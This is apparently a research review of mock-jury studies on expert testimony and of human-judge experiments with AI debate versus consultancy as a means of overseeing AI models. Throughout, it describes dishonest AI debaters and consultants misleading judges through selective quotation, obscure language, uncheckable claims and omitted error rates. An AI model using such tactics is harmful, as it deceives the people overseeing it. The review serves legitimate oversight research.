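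In another experiment, students decided whether a man in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard 25 facts suggesting that he had and 25 suggesting that he had not. Beforehand, half the students had read about similar cases in which the defendant had usually acted unlawfully. These students were more likely to find the man guilty if one person presented all the facts than if a prosecutor and a defender each presented half. For the other students, it made no significant difference who presented the facts.

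This seems to show that opposing advocates can counteract a decision-maker's bias. But Damaska objects that the experiment had no correct answer, so the students who followed their bias could have been right. The students also had to accept all 50 statements as true, which made their task more like listening to closing arguments than working out what had happened.

The experiment also found that whichever side spoke last had more influence. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982), the psychologist D. C. Pennington kept more of the structure of a real trial and found that earlier evidence had more influence. Michael and colleagues had the debaters submit each pair of statements simultaneously, which reduces the risk that order will sway the judge, although the judge still has to read one statement first.

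Participants in these mock trials generally thought adversarial procedure was fairer, whichever side they were on. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany preferred it. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, 111 students faced a charge they knew was false, and those who had an adversarial trial also thought the verdict was more accurate. But Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, found that the public associates inquisitorial procedure with factual accuracy and adversarial procedure with fair treatment. Neither result shows which procedure produces more correct verdicts. A debate judge could likewise find a debate fair and convincing and still choose the wrong answer.

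The experiments may also exaggerate the differences between real courts. Diamond and Zeisel, reviewing Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book *Procedural Justice*, say that the experiments' version of the inquisitorial system was sometimes close to a parody. European courts have lawyers on both sides, who suggest evidence and can question witnesses after the trial judge has finished. The reviewers thought the best procedure might lie between the two extremes, which would suggest letting a debate judge ask questions as well as read the debaters' statements.

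According to Sevier, Thibaut and Walker proposed in 1978 that courts should use adversarial procedure for conflicts of interest, in which one party gains what the other loses, but that an inquisitorial body should settle scientific questions. They reasoned that everyone benefits from the right answer to a scientific question, and that a neutral investigator who controls the whole inquiry is more likely to find the relevant information.

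Their proposal depends on an investigator who is both neutral and competent. Developers would turn to AI debate when the human judge lacks the competence to investigate and nobody can confirm that the AI system is neutral. The proposal is therefore a weaker argument against AI debate than it seems, even though developers want to use debate largely for factual questions.

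## Can jurors tell sound expert testimony from unsound?

American courts mostly settle scientific disputes the way Thibaut and Walker advised against. Each side hires its own experts, and jurors without scientific training decide whom to believe. In experiments, jurors notice some serious flaws in an expert's research but overlook others. An opposing expert can make them doubt sound testimony as well as unsound. They do better when a lawyer points out the flaw and they can then discuss it. Studies of real juries are more encouraging, but they rarely show whether a verdict was right.

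Courts need experts because jurors lack specialist knowledge, but without that knowledge jurors can hardly tell which expert is right. Saks (2023) calls this the "expert dilemma". Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, traces it to the American jurist Learned Hand, who raised it in 1901. The judge of an AI debate faces the same dilemma whenever the debaters understand the subject better than the judge does.

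To guard against unsound testimony, courts require experts to testify under oath, let the other side cross-examine them and call its own expert, and can appoint a neutral one. AI debate relies mainly on opposing experts and cross-examination, so it matters whether these two work in court.

### How mock trials work

Researchers seldom know which expert in a real trial was right, so they mostly use mock juries. Volunteers read, hear or watch a shortened trial, then give a verdict and rate the witnesses. Because the researchers write the testimony, they can have an expert describe a sound study to one group and a flawed version of it to another, and keep everything else the same. If both groups respond alike, the jurors either missed the flaw or didn't think it mattered.

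Mock jurors know their verdict has no consequences. They usually spend an hour or two on a case that would take days in court, and many experiments leave out the jury's discussion. These differences seriously limit what the experiments show about real trials, but they matter less for AI debate, where a judge may well read a short exchange and decide alone.

### Complex language and credentials

According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who cannot follow an argument will judge it by who is making it. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) tested this in *Complex Scientific Testimony* by showing 54 mock jurors a one-hour video of a trial. A worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. A biochemist testified for him, and an epidemiologist for the company he was suing.

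The researchers varied only the biochemist's language and credentials. In the plain version, he said that PCBs had caused liver disease in rats, mice and monkeys, while in the complex version he spoke of "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. His credentials were either degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer publications. The company's expert always had impressive credentials and used complex language.

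| Biochemist's testimony | Credentials | Sided with the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Impressive | 91% | 96% |
| Complex | Modest | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Impressive | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Modest | 83% | 70% |

Impressive credentials nearly doubled the estimated chance that PCBs were to blame when the testimony was complex, but made no significant difference when it was plain.

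The verdicts are weaker evidence than the estimates. Cooper and colleagues report that the gap between 91% and 64% would almost never arise by chance (p = 0.001). But the groups had only 12 and 16 people, so the percentages correspond to about 11 of 12 and 10 of 16. The same test gives p = 0.18 for those counts. The trial also had no cross-examination, and the jurors did not discuss the case.

Two copies of the same AI system have the same credentials, so a judge could not use credentials to choose between them. The effect of language is more worrying. The biochemist with impressive credentials was more convincing when he was hard to understand (96%) than when he spoke plainly (53%), so a debater with a reputation for expertise might gain from being obscure. A rule requiring plain language might remove this advantage with little loss, since the plain version contained the same information.

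This experiment shows what swayed jurors, but not whether it misled them, because neither expert was right or wrong. To find out whether jurors recognise bad science, researchers have to vary the quality of the science.

### Which flaws do jurors notice?

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez did this in 2009 with a lawsuit about sexual harassment at work. The plaintiff's expert described an experiment on whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women. In the sound version, some men saw sexualised advertisements and others saw ordinary ones, and then a woman who did not know which they had seen interviewed them. Other mock jurors heard about a version with one of these flaws:

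- **No control group.** All the men saw sexualised advertisements, so the expert had nothing to compare their behaviour with.
- **A confound.** One woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest. Any difference between the groups might have been due to the interviewer.
- **Experimenter bias.** The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have influenced the interview.

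Jurors rated the study and the expert lower when the study had no control group, but not when it had a confound or a biased interviewer. None of these flaws affected their verdicts.

In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) found much the same in a different kind of case. They had 223 members of the public read a 16-page summary of a child sexual abuse trial. An expert for the defence described an experiment showing that suggestive questions can distort children's memories. The jurors rated the experiment's quality from 1 to 7.

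| Version of the study | Quality rating | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.85 | 65% |
| No control group | 3.77 | 73% |
| Confound | 4.28 | 55% |
| Experimenter bias | 4.32 | 67% |

Only the missing control group lowered the rating significantly, and the differences in verdicts could easily be due to chance. McAuliff and Duckworth conclude that jurors did not detect the other two flaws. This may be slightly too harsh. Both flaws lowered the average rating by about half a point, and an experiment with fewer than 60 people per group could easily miss a real effect of that size.

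When the researchers asked jurors about the relevant details afterwards, 86% of those who had read the version with the confound remembered it correctly, as did 90% of those who had read about the biased interviewer. So most of them knew what the expert had done but apparently didn't see why it was a problem. An opposing debater could fill this gap by explaining why a fact the judge already knows is important.

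Legal training does not seem to help people spot flawed research. McAuliff and Duckworth describe an earlier study in which trial judges decided whether to allow similar testimony about workplace harassment. Of the judges who read about a sound study, 17% would have admitted the testimony, compared with 11% when the study lacked a control group, 17% when it had a confound and 24% when it used a biased interviewer. These differences were not statistically significant. In another study, lawyers rated research as equally reliable with and without a control group.

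Newer evidence also suggests that people may notice the quality of a study without letting it affect their decision. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) gave people short criminal cases, each with a summary of memory research that cast doubt on the evidence against the suspect. Laypeople were more confident in studies with about 1,000 participants than in those with about 10 (68 points to 53 in one experiment, 65 to 54 in another). People with doctorates were also more confident in a replication or a meta-analysis than in a single original study, but laypeople were not. Nobody was more confident in research that the scientists had preregistered, meaning they had published their plan in advance.

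None of these features changed how guilty people thought the suspect was. That may not have been a mistake, since research showing that suggestive questions *can* distort memory is little help in judging whether a particular witness is wrong. Debate judges could make a more serious mistake of this kind if they agreed that a debater had discredited a study but didn't reconsider the conclusion that rested on it.

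### Opposing experts

If jurors overlook flaws, an expert for the other side might point them out. But jurors could respond to the second expert in two very different ways. *Sensitisation* means that they become better at telling strong evidence from weak. General scepticism means that they trust all the evidence less, whether or not it deserves it. These invented credibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show the difference:

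| | Expert with a sound study | Expert with a flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 5 | 5 |
| Opposing expert causes scepticism | 3 | 3 |
| Opposing expert causes sensitisation | 5 | 3 |

Researchers who tested only flawed evidence could not tell these responses apart, because the rating falls from 5 to 3 in both. Scepticism might still be useful in consultancy, but it does not help the judge of a debate choose between the two sides.

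In *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, Levett and Kovera varied the quality of a defence expert's study and the prosecution's response to it. Some mock jurors read no opposing testimony, some read standard opposing testimony, and others read testimony from an expert who criticised the study's methods. The opposing experts made jurors sceptical of expert testimony in general but did not make them more sensitive to flaws in the study.

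Later accounts of this 2008 experiment differ over whether jurors noticed the flaws. Hans says they recognised the difference between the good and bad studies. McAuliff and Duckworth say jurors' ratings differed only when the opposing expert criticised the methods, and even then the difference was only marginally significant. In both accounts, an opposing expert also damaged sound testimony. Jurors who see two experts disagree may decide that the science is unsettled, or that experts say whatever their side pays them to say.

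Opposing experts have had clearer effects on forensic evidence. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, had 1,716 adults consider a case in which the prosecution's expert had matched a fingerprint to the defendant. An expert for the defence replied in one of three ways:

- People who compare fingerprints sometimes make mistakes.
- This print was too poor to compare with anyone's.
- This print did not come from the defendant.

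Mitchell and Garrett found that all three replies weakened the fingerprint evidence, but the general warning about mistakes was the least effective. How well the replies worked also depended on whether jurors worried more about convicting the innocent or acquitting the guilty. In a 2024 study by Brandon Garrett and colleagues, described by Hans, a defence witness reduced the impact of a firearms examiner's testimony by presenting research on the limits of such examinations.

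These results show that a rebuttal can strongly influence jurors, but making them doubt fingerprint evidence improves their judgment only if the evidence is weak. A dishonest expert could also testify that a genuine match excludes the defendant. The most effective replies concerned the particular print, which jurors had no obvious way to assess, so an AI debater might persuade a judge with specific claims that the judge cannot check. The honest debater would then have to find evidence that the judge is able to verify.

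### Cross-examination

In a 1999 experiment by Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert that Hans cites, cross-examination did not make students more sensitive to the quality of an expert's research. In 2015, however, Jacqueline Austin and Margaret Kovera reported that it can teach jurors about a missing control group. But according to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, jurors have trouble recognising more sophisticated flaws, and most have no training in scientific reasoning.

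In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) came closer to the conditions of an AI debate by having a sound expert face an unsound one. They adapted the PCB case for 192 students, who formed 32 juries of six. One expert had a published rat study with a control group and realistic doses, while the other had an unpublished study with no control group and less realistic doses. The researchers varied which side had the better study and gave the two experts similar credentials and fees.

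In every trial, lawyers questioned both experts about their qualifications, their pay and how often they testified for the same side. In half of the trials, a lawyer also exposed the flaws in the weaker study. The students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after discussing the case:

| Cross-examination | Sound expert, before → after | Unsound expert, before → after |
|---|---|---|
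| Credentials and pay only | 4.64 → 4.76 | 4.88 → 4.36 |
| Also the flaws in the weaker study | 4.52 → 5.07 | 4.45 → 3.52 |

Before discussion, the students who had heard a lawyer explain the flaws rated the two experts almost equally. After discussion, they trusted the sound expert much more than the unsound one. Their trust in the sound expert had also risen, so they had become sensitised rather than generally sceptical. The lawyer's explanation was not enough on its own for them to tell the experts apart, which is a concern for any debate with a single judge.

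The effect on verdicts is less clear. Salerno and colleagues combined each student's verdict and confidence into a score from 1 (certain of the unsound side) to 22 (certain of the sound side). In their statistical model, exposing the flaws improved this score by about 4 points, but the simple averages after discussion, 17.5 and 16.5, differ by only about 1 point.

Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the better study supported. About a fifth of the juries reached no agreement in the half hour allowed, so roughly as many agreed on the wrong verdict as on the right one. This is hard to reconcile with the individual scores, which clearly favoured the sound side. 80% of the juries' comments about the experts concerned the content of the testimony, so they had not ignored the science. Students who favoured the sound side were more persuasive when they added some remarks about credentials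 or pay.

This experiment made the task easier by leaving the sound study's methods unchallenged. A dishonest debater would attack them, and the judge would have to work out which of two technical criticisms was serious.

### Match statistics and error rates

Forensic experts often express their evidence as a probability. If DNA from a crime scene matches the defendant, the expert may give the random match probability, the chance that a randomly chosen person would match too. Hans reports that jurors give more weight to rarer matches, but that the wording also affects them. A probability of 0.001 impresses people more than "1 in 1,000", although the two are equal. People who are good with numbers are less affected by such differences in wording.

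Jurors can also misunderstand what the number means. Suppose that 1% of people would match by chance. The *prosecutor's fallacy* is to conclude that the defendant is 99% likely to be guilty. The *defence attorney's fallacy* is to dismiss the match because many other people would match as well. The correct approach combines the match with the other evidence using Bayes' rule. A match that is certain if the defendant left the DNA, and has a 1% chance otherwise, multiplies the odds by 100:

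| Chance that the defendant left the DNA, from other evidence alone | Chance after the match |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

The prosecutor's 99% is therefore right only if, before considering the DNA evidence, there was a 50% chance that the defendant had left the DNA. Even then, 99% is the chance that the DNA is the defendant's, not the chance that the defendant is guilty.

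Laboratory mistakes can be a much more common cause of false DNA matches than coincidence. If the random match probability is one in a billion, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one test out of 100, a reported match multiplies the odds that the suspect is the source by about 100, not by a billion. Hans cites a study by Jason Schklar and Shari Diamond in which jurors' existing beliefs about laboratory errors and tampering affected how much weight they gave a DNA match. In the fingerprint experiment, a warning about errors in general had less effect than a claim about the particular print. A debater could mislead a judge by quoting an impressive statistic that is accurate but leaves out the main source of error. The opponent would have to point out the error rate and show the judge how much it changes the answer.

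### Does instruction help?

Simple aids can help jurors understand scientific evidence. Hans and colleagues showed mock jurors a one-hour trial in which experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA (DNA inherited from the mother) from hairs in a suspect's sweatshirt. Some jurors received a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, and some received a checklist for reaching a decision. Both aids improved jurors' understanding. Taking notes and asking questions often help in other studies but did not help here, and the trial may have been too short.

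*Science in the Jury Box*, which reports on the same project, found that jurors as a group understood the biology moderately well, and better after discussing it. Hans adds that jurors with less formal education gained the most from the discussion. Jurors with more reservations about science understood the evidence less well.

A few studies suggest that short tutorials can teach people about statistics and scientific causation. In one small study, a video for jurors in patent trials greatly increased their knowledge of the patent process. Some patent lawyers objected to the video because they thought it favoured the patent office's view. The same concern would arise in an AI debate if a debater, or another copy of the same system, wrote the tutorial. Developers could avoid this by preparing general lessons on control groups, confounds and error rates before anyone knows which side the lessons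 will help.

The mitochondrial DNA trial and the patent video are good evidence that people can learn the material, but only weak evidence that they will then choose the right expert, because better comprehension does not guarantee a better verdict.

### What real juries do

Some researchers have a much more favourable view of jurors, based largely on real trials. Shari Diamond, Neil Vidmar and colleagues videotaped jury deliberations in 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Jurors asked experts 257 questions. According to Hans, only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, while a third were about what had caused the injury or damage in dispute. In the deliberations, jurors tried to assess whether the experts' testimony was accurate, and the jurors who understood the evidence best tended to have the most influence.

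Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials that scholars or journalists had already studied closely, on subjects such as groundwater pollution and junk bonds. He rated 11 of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible. Hans concludes from such work that misunderstanding the evidence seldom leads juries to the wrong verdict.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, which describes Kovera's research, is much less favourable. It concludes that trial judges, lawyers and juries all evaluate expert evidence poorly, and that cross-examination and opposing experts help only sometimes.

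The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. The Arizona recordings show that jurors engage with the content of expert testimony, but not that they judge it correctly. In the experiment by Salerno and colleagues, the students also talked mostly about content, yet most of their juries failed to agree on the sounder verdict. Lempert judged verdicts by whether they were defensible, and either verdict may be defensible when the evidence is close.

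Jurors can also reach a sensible verdict without understanding all the science. In one of Lempert's cases, about trade secrets, the chemistry seems to have mystified the jurors, but nearly all of them favoured sensible verdicts because a fair outcome didn't depend on it. The judge of a technical AI debate will often be unable to avoid the technical question, because it is the one to decide.

Lempert attributed the least defensible verdicts mainly to mistakes by people other than the jurors. In a trial about asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos, an expert for the plaintiffs testified that the disease gets worse over time. The jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. The disease varies from person to person, but the defence called no witness to say so. A debate judge would depend just as much on an opponent who knows what is missing and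 says it.

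## Do human judges of debates reach the right answer?

Debate experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can check whether the judges were right, which they can't do for most trials. In most of the recent experiments, people judged more accurately after a debate than before it. In the main experiments where debaters could show genuine quotations from a story hidden from the judges, 78–88% of verdicts were right. The figures were lower for claims about COVID-19 (70%) and unfamiliar technology (58%), and debate gave no benefit in the earliest experiments.

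### Early experiments with short debates

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one, each using up to 500 characters plus one to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question, enough time to look something up in the story but not to read it. They saw only the story for some questions, the story and the quotations for others, and the story, the quotations and the arguments for the rest.

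The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments did not help. The quarter of the workers who said they mistrusted the arguments were no more accurate than the others.

One possible reason was that the writers had not replied to each other, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the false argument. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), therefore added a rebuttal to each argument. The 16 judges, chosen for their high scores in a pilot, had five minutes per question and could abstain. They answered 72.2% of questions correctly with the arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% with only the story and quotations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

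These results are weaker evidence against debate than they seem. Even judges who weren't shown the arguments saw quotations picked by writers on both sides, which is part of what a debate provides. Judges could also search the story, so they needed the debaters less than judges without access to it would.

### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not give judges the story, and they let each debate run until the judge chose to stop. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimate that the best possible score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

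The 10-point gap is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). With this many sessions, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. The researchers started the consultancy sessions several months after the debates, and the mix of participants changed during the study.

Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Judges were also better calibrated in debates, where their final confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 17 in consultancies. Even so, debate judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

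The researchers read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and often found more than one cause. In 46% of the debates among them, the honest debater had not made good use of the evidence in the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, which left no chance for a reply. Developers could prevent that mistake by requiring another round. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which is a harder problem to fix.

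When GPT-4 played the debaters and consultants, judges did no better with debate (78% correct) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much of the story per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the dishonest consultant was GPT-4 and 60% when it was a person. Because GPT-4 misled few judges as a dishonest consultant, adding an opponent left little to correct.

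Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model selected the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their decisions best. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, on a different set of questions.

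The judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters after each round or only read a finished transcript. This is surprising, because a judge who asks questions can steer the debate towards whatever is unclear, and Irving and Askell had changed their own debates to allow questions. Questions may matter more when the judge could misunderstand the subject, as in their example from computer science.

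The honest debater's choice of evidence was again the main weakness. It picked poor quotations in 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker AI models debated. Stronger models might therefore raise accuracy further, although dishonest debaters would improve too. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that the honest side's advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive, while more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

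### What verified quotations contributed

In both experiments, software marked the genuine quotations, so a judge could trust the quoted words without trusting the debater. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 of the 16 judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations.

The researchers used AI judges to test how much the quotations helped. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not show quotations, because it was easier to lie. Accuracy was highest when debaters could show quotations but not argue, so the freedom to argue seems to have helped the dishonest side more. This finding may not apply to people, but Parrish and colleagues similarly found that human judges benefited from quotations and not from arguments.

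An opponent is still useful, because the amount of genuine evidence matters less than who selects it. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges did worse with human consultants than with pairs of human debaters, even though the consultants revealed more of the story (an average of 5.8%, compared with 3.5%). A dishonest consultant can quote many passages and leave out the one that settles the question, but an opponent has a strong incentive to find that passage and show it to the judge.

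Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot and the judge could not tell. An accurate quote is also better evidence about a story than about a scientific question, because whatever a story says about its characters is true, whereas a scientific paper can be wrong.

### Debates about COVID-19

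The judges in the story experiments had no reason to favour either answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong opinions. They screened 650 people and selected 68 from the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles.

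GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and the researchers gave it relevant sources to cite. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions. Before and after each session, the judges said whether the claim was true and how confident they were. The study included 448 debate and 448 consultancy sessions. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
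|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. As a result, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges, but only 4.7 points higher for sceptical judges, a gap that could be chance. Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most because they measure its benefit against consultancy.

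In the published results, when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges chose it 71% of the time and sceptical judges 53% of the time. When the consultant argued for the right answer, the two groups agreed with it at similar rates, 86% and 82%. Sceptical judges may simply have been warier of a single adviser.

The experiment shows that debate can help people with sceptical views, but it is a weaker test of prior beliefs than it appears, because sceptical judges began almost as accurate as mainstream ones, at 62% and 64%. Many claims were specific, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks, and a person's general view of the pandemic is a poor guide to questions like this.

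Judges were less likely to correct a wrong first answer after a debate if they had been confident in it. Among those with at most 40% confidence in their wrong answer, 62% changed to the right one, compared with 33% of those who were at least 70% confident. After consultancy, 42% of the confident judges changed to the right answer, but the difference from debate could be due to chance.

Debate also improved judges' calibration, which the researchers measured with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

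Someone who always reported 50% confidence, as if guessing, would score 0.25. Consultancy judges did considerably worse than this, and debate judges did only slightly better. A judge who was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would score 0.21. The debate judges scored worse than that because they were overconfident, particularly when they reported more than 80% confidence.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

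Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics. In the main debate experiment, 92 people each judged one debate alone, and another 80 judged a consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three turns of up to 100 words each, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false beliefs roughly equal, randomly removing some from the larger group where necessary, so about half of the debate judges started with a false belief about the topic.

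They then answered a narrower question, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had funded early research and then decided that such flights were not viable. The second answer is false, but it will seem more likely to someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist. In the debate, one side pointed out that the supersonic airliner Concorde entered service in 1976. The other insisted that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, so there was nothing to ban. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on.

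The table shows how often judges answered the narrower question correctly.

| Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate, all (92)** | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| – with a true general belief (47) | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| – with a false general belief (45) | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| **Consultancy, all (80)** | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| – with a true general belief (48) | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| – with a false general belief (32) | 37.5% | 34.4% |

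The improvement with debate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests). Nineteen judges changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed from right to wrong.

The judges' final accuracy was less impressive. Only 53 of the 92 (58%) were right, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Judges who had started with a false general belief were still wrong more often than right.

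The judges also started unusually low, at 41.3%, which left more room for improvement. In two other experiments, judges gave individual verdicts after a debate before discussing it in groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither rise was statistically significant. Across all three experiments, the 324 judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. That is clearly better than chance, and a gain of 10 points is probably a better estimate than 16.

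Consultancy made judges more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 for debate judges. After a debate, highly confident judges were right more often. In a larger sample that included judges from one of the group experiments, about 74% of verdicts from judges who were at least 75% confident were right, compared with 61% of all verdicts.

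To test whether a debate helps people answer related questions, the researchers had another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same topic. For example, someone who learned about Concorde from the debate on the flight ban might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original questions and 58.4% on the related ones.

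Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% in the main experiment. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance. The true difference between the two experiments could be anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are compatible with full transfer or none.

Two features of the design may have made the debates easier to judge than real ones. Each debater had to argue in line with one of the general statements, so the dishonest debater sometimes had to deny that a well-known technology existed when a subtler lie might have worked better. The researchers also wrote the true and false answers themselves, without having experts check them.

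### Correcting judges and misleading them

Overall accuracy can hide changes in both directions, because some judges correct a mistake while others abandon a right answer. The percentages published by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues make it possible to work out how many judges did each:

| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
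| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Technology, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Technology, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was that it misled far fewer people who started with the right answer; it was no better at correcting those who started with the wrong one. A dishonest consultant has nobody to contradict it, while a dishonest debater faces an opponent who gives the judge reasons to keep the right answer.

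This is a real benefit, but developers most need debate to help on questions where people's first answers are often wrong. In these two experiments, more than half of the people who started with the wrong answer still had it after the debate.

### Beating consultancy and beating an unaided judge

The next table compares the main experiments. The last column shows accuracy with debate and, in brackets, the difference from the baseline in percentage points.

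| Experiment | Who debated | What the judge could check | Starting accuracy | Baseline | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Writers | The story, for 90 seconds | Not measured | Story and quotations | No gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Writers | The story, for up to 5 minutes | Not measured | Story and quotations: 74.8% | 72.2% (−3) |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | About 50% | Consultancy: 74% | 84% (+10) |
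| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations | About 50% | Consultancy: 80% | 78% (−2) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Verified quotations | 60% | Consultancy: 78% | 88% (+10) |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Sources cited by the debaters | 63.2% | Consultancy: 60.0% | 70.1% (+10) |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing beyond the debate | 41.3% | Consultancy: 48.8% | 57.6% (+9) |

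Debate beat consultancy in four experiments, by 9 or 10 points each time. That margin shows how much an opponent adds. The gain over starting accuracy, which shows whether judges are better off with a debate than without one, varied much more, from about 34 points with human debaters to 7 points on COVID-19.

Debate can beat consultancy without making judges more accurate, because consultancy can make them less accurate. A judge who believes every consultant will score 50%, however much they knew beforehand. Someone who would score 70% alone and 65% after a debate might score even lower after a consultancy. In the COVID-19 study, judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Improvement during the debates accounted for 7 of those points, and the rest came from a slight decline during the consultancies and a small difference in starting accuracy.

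Comparing judges with their own first answers is therefore a better test of whether debate helps, but people may improve simply because they think about the question a second time. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues had a group that answered twice with no debate or consultancy in between. Thinking again probably doesn't explain much of the gain, since consultancy judges also answered twice and became slightly less accurate overall.

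*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses AI judges that see a problem and a proposed answer, with or without a critic's argument. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped in that study only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If this also holds for people, debate will add little on questions the judge can already assess as well as the AI can.

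Another useful baseline is to give the judge a separate case for each answer, with no rebuttals. Researchers call this double consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares it with debate, again using AI judges:

| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

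On the easier questions, almost all of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides. On the harder ones, hearing both sides accounted for 5 of the 9 points, and the rebuttals could account for the other 4. None of the human-judge experiments in the comparison table included double consultancy, so it is unclear how much of debate's 10-point lead in them came from rebuttals.

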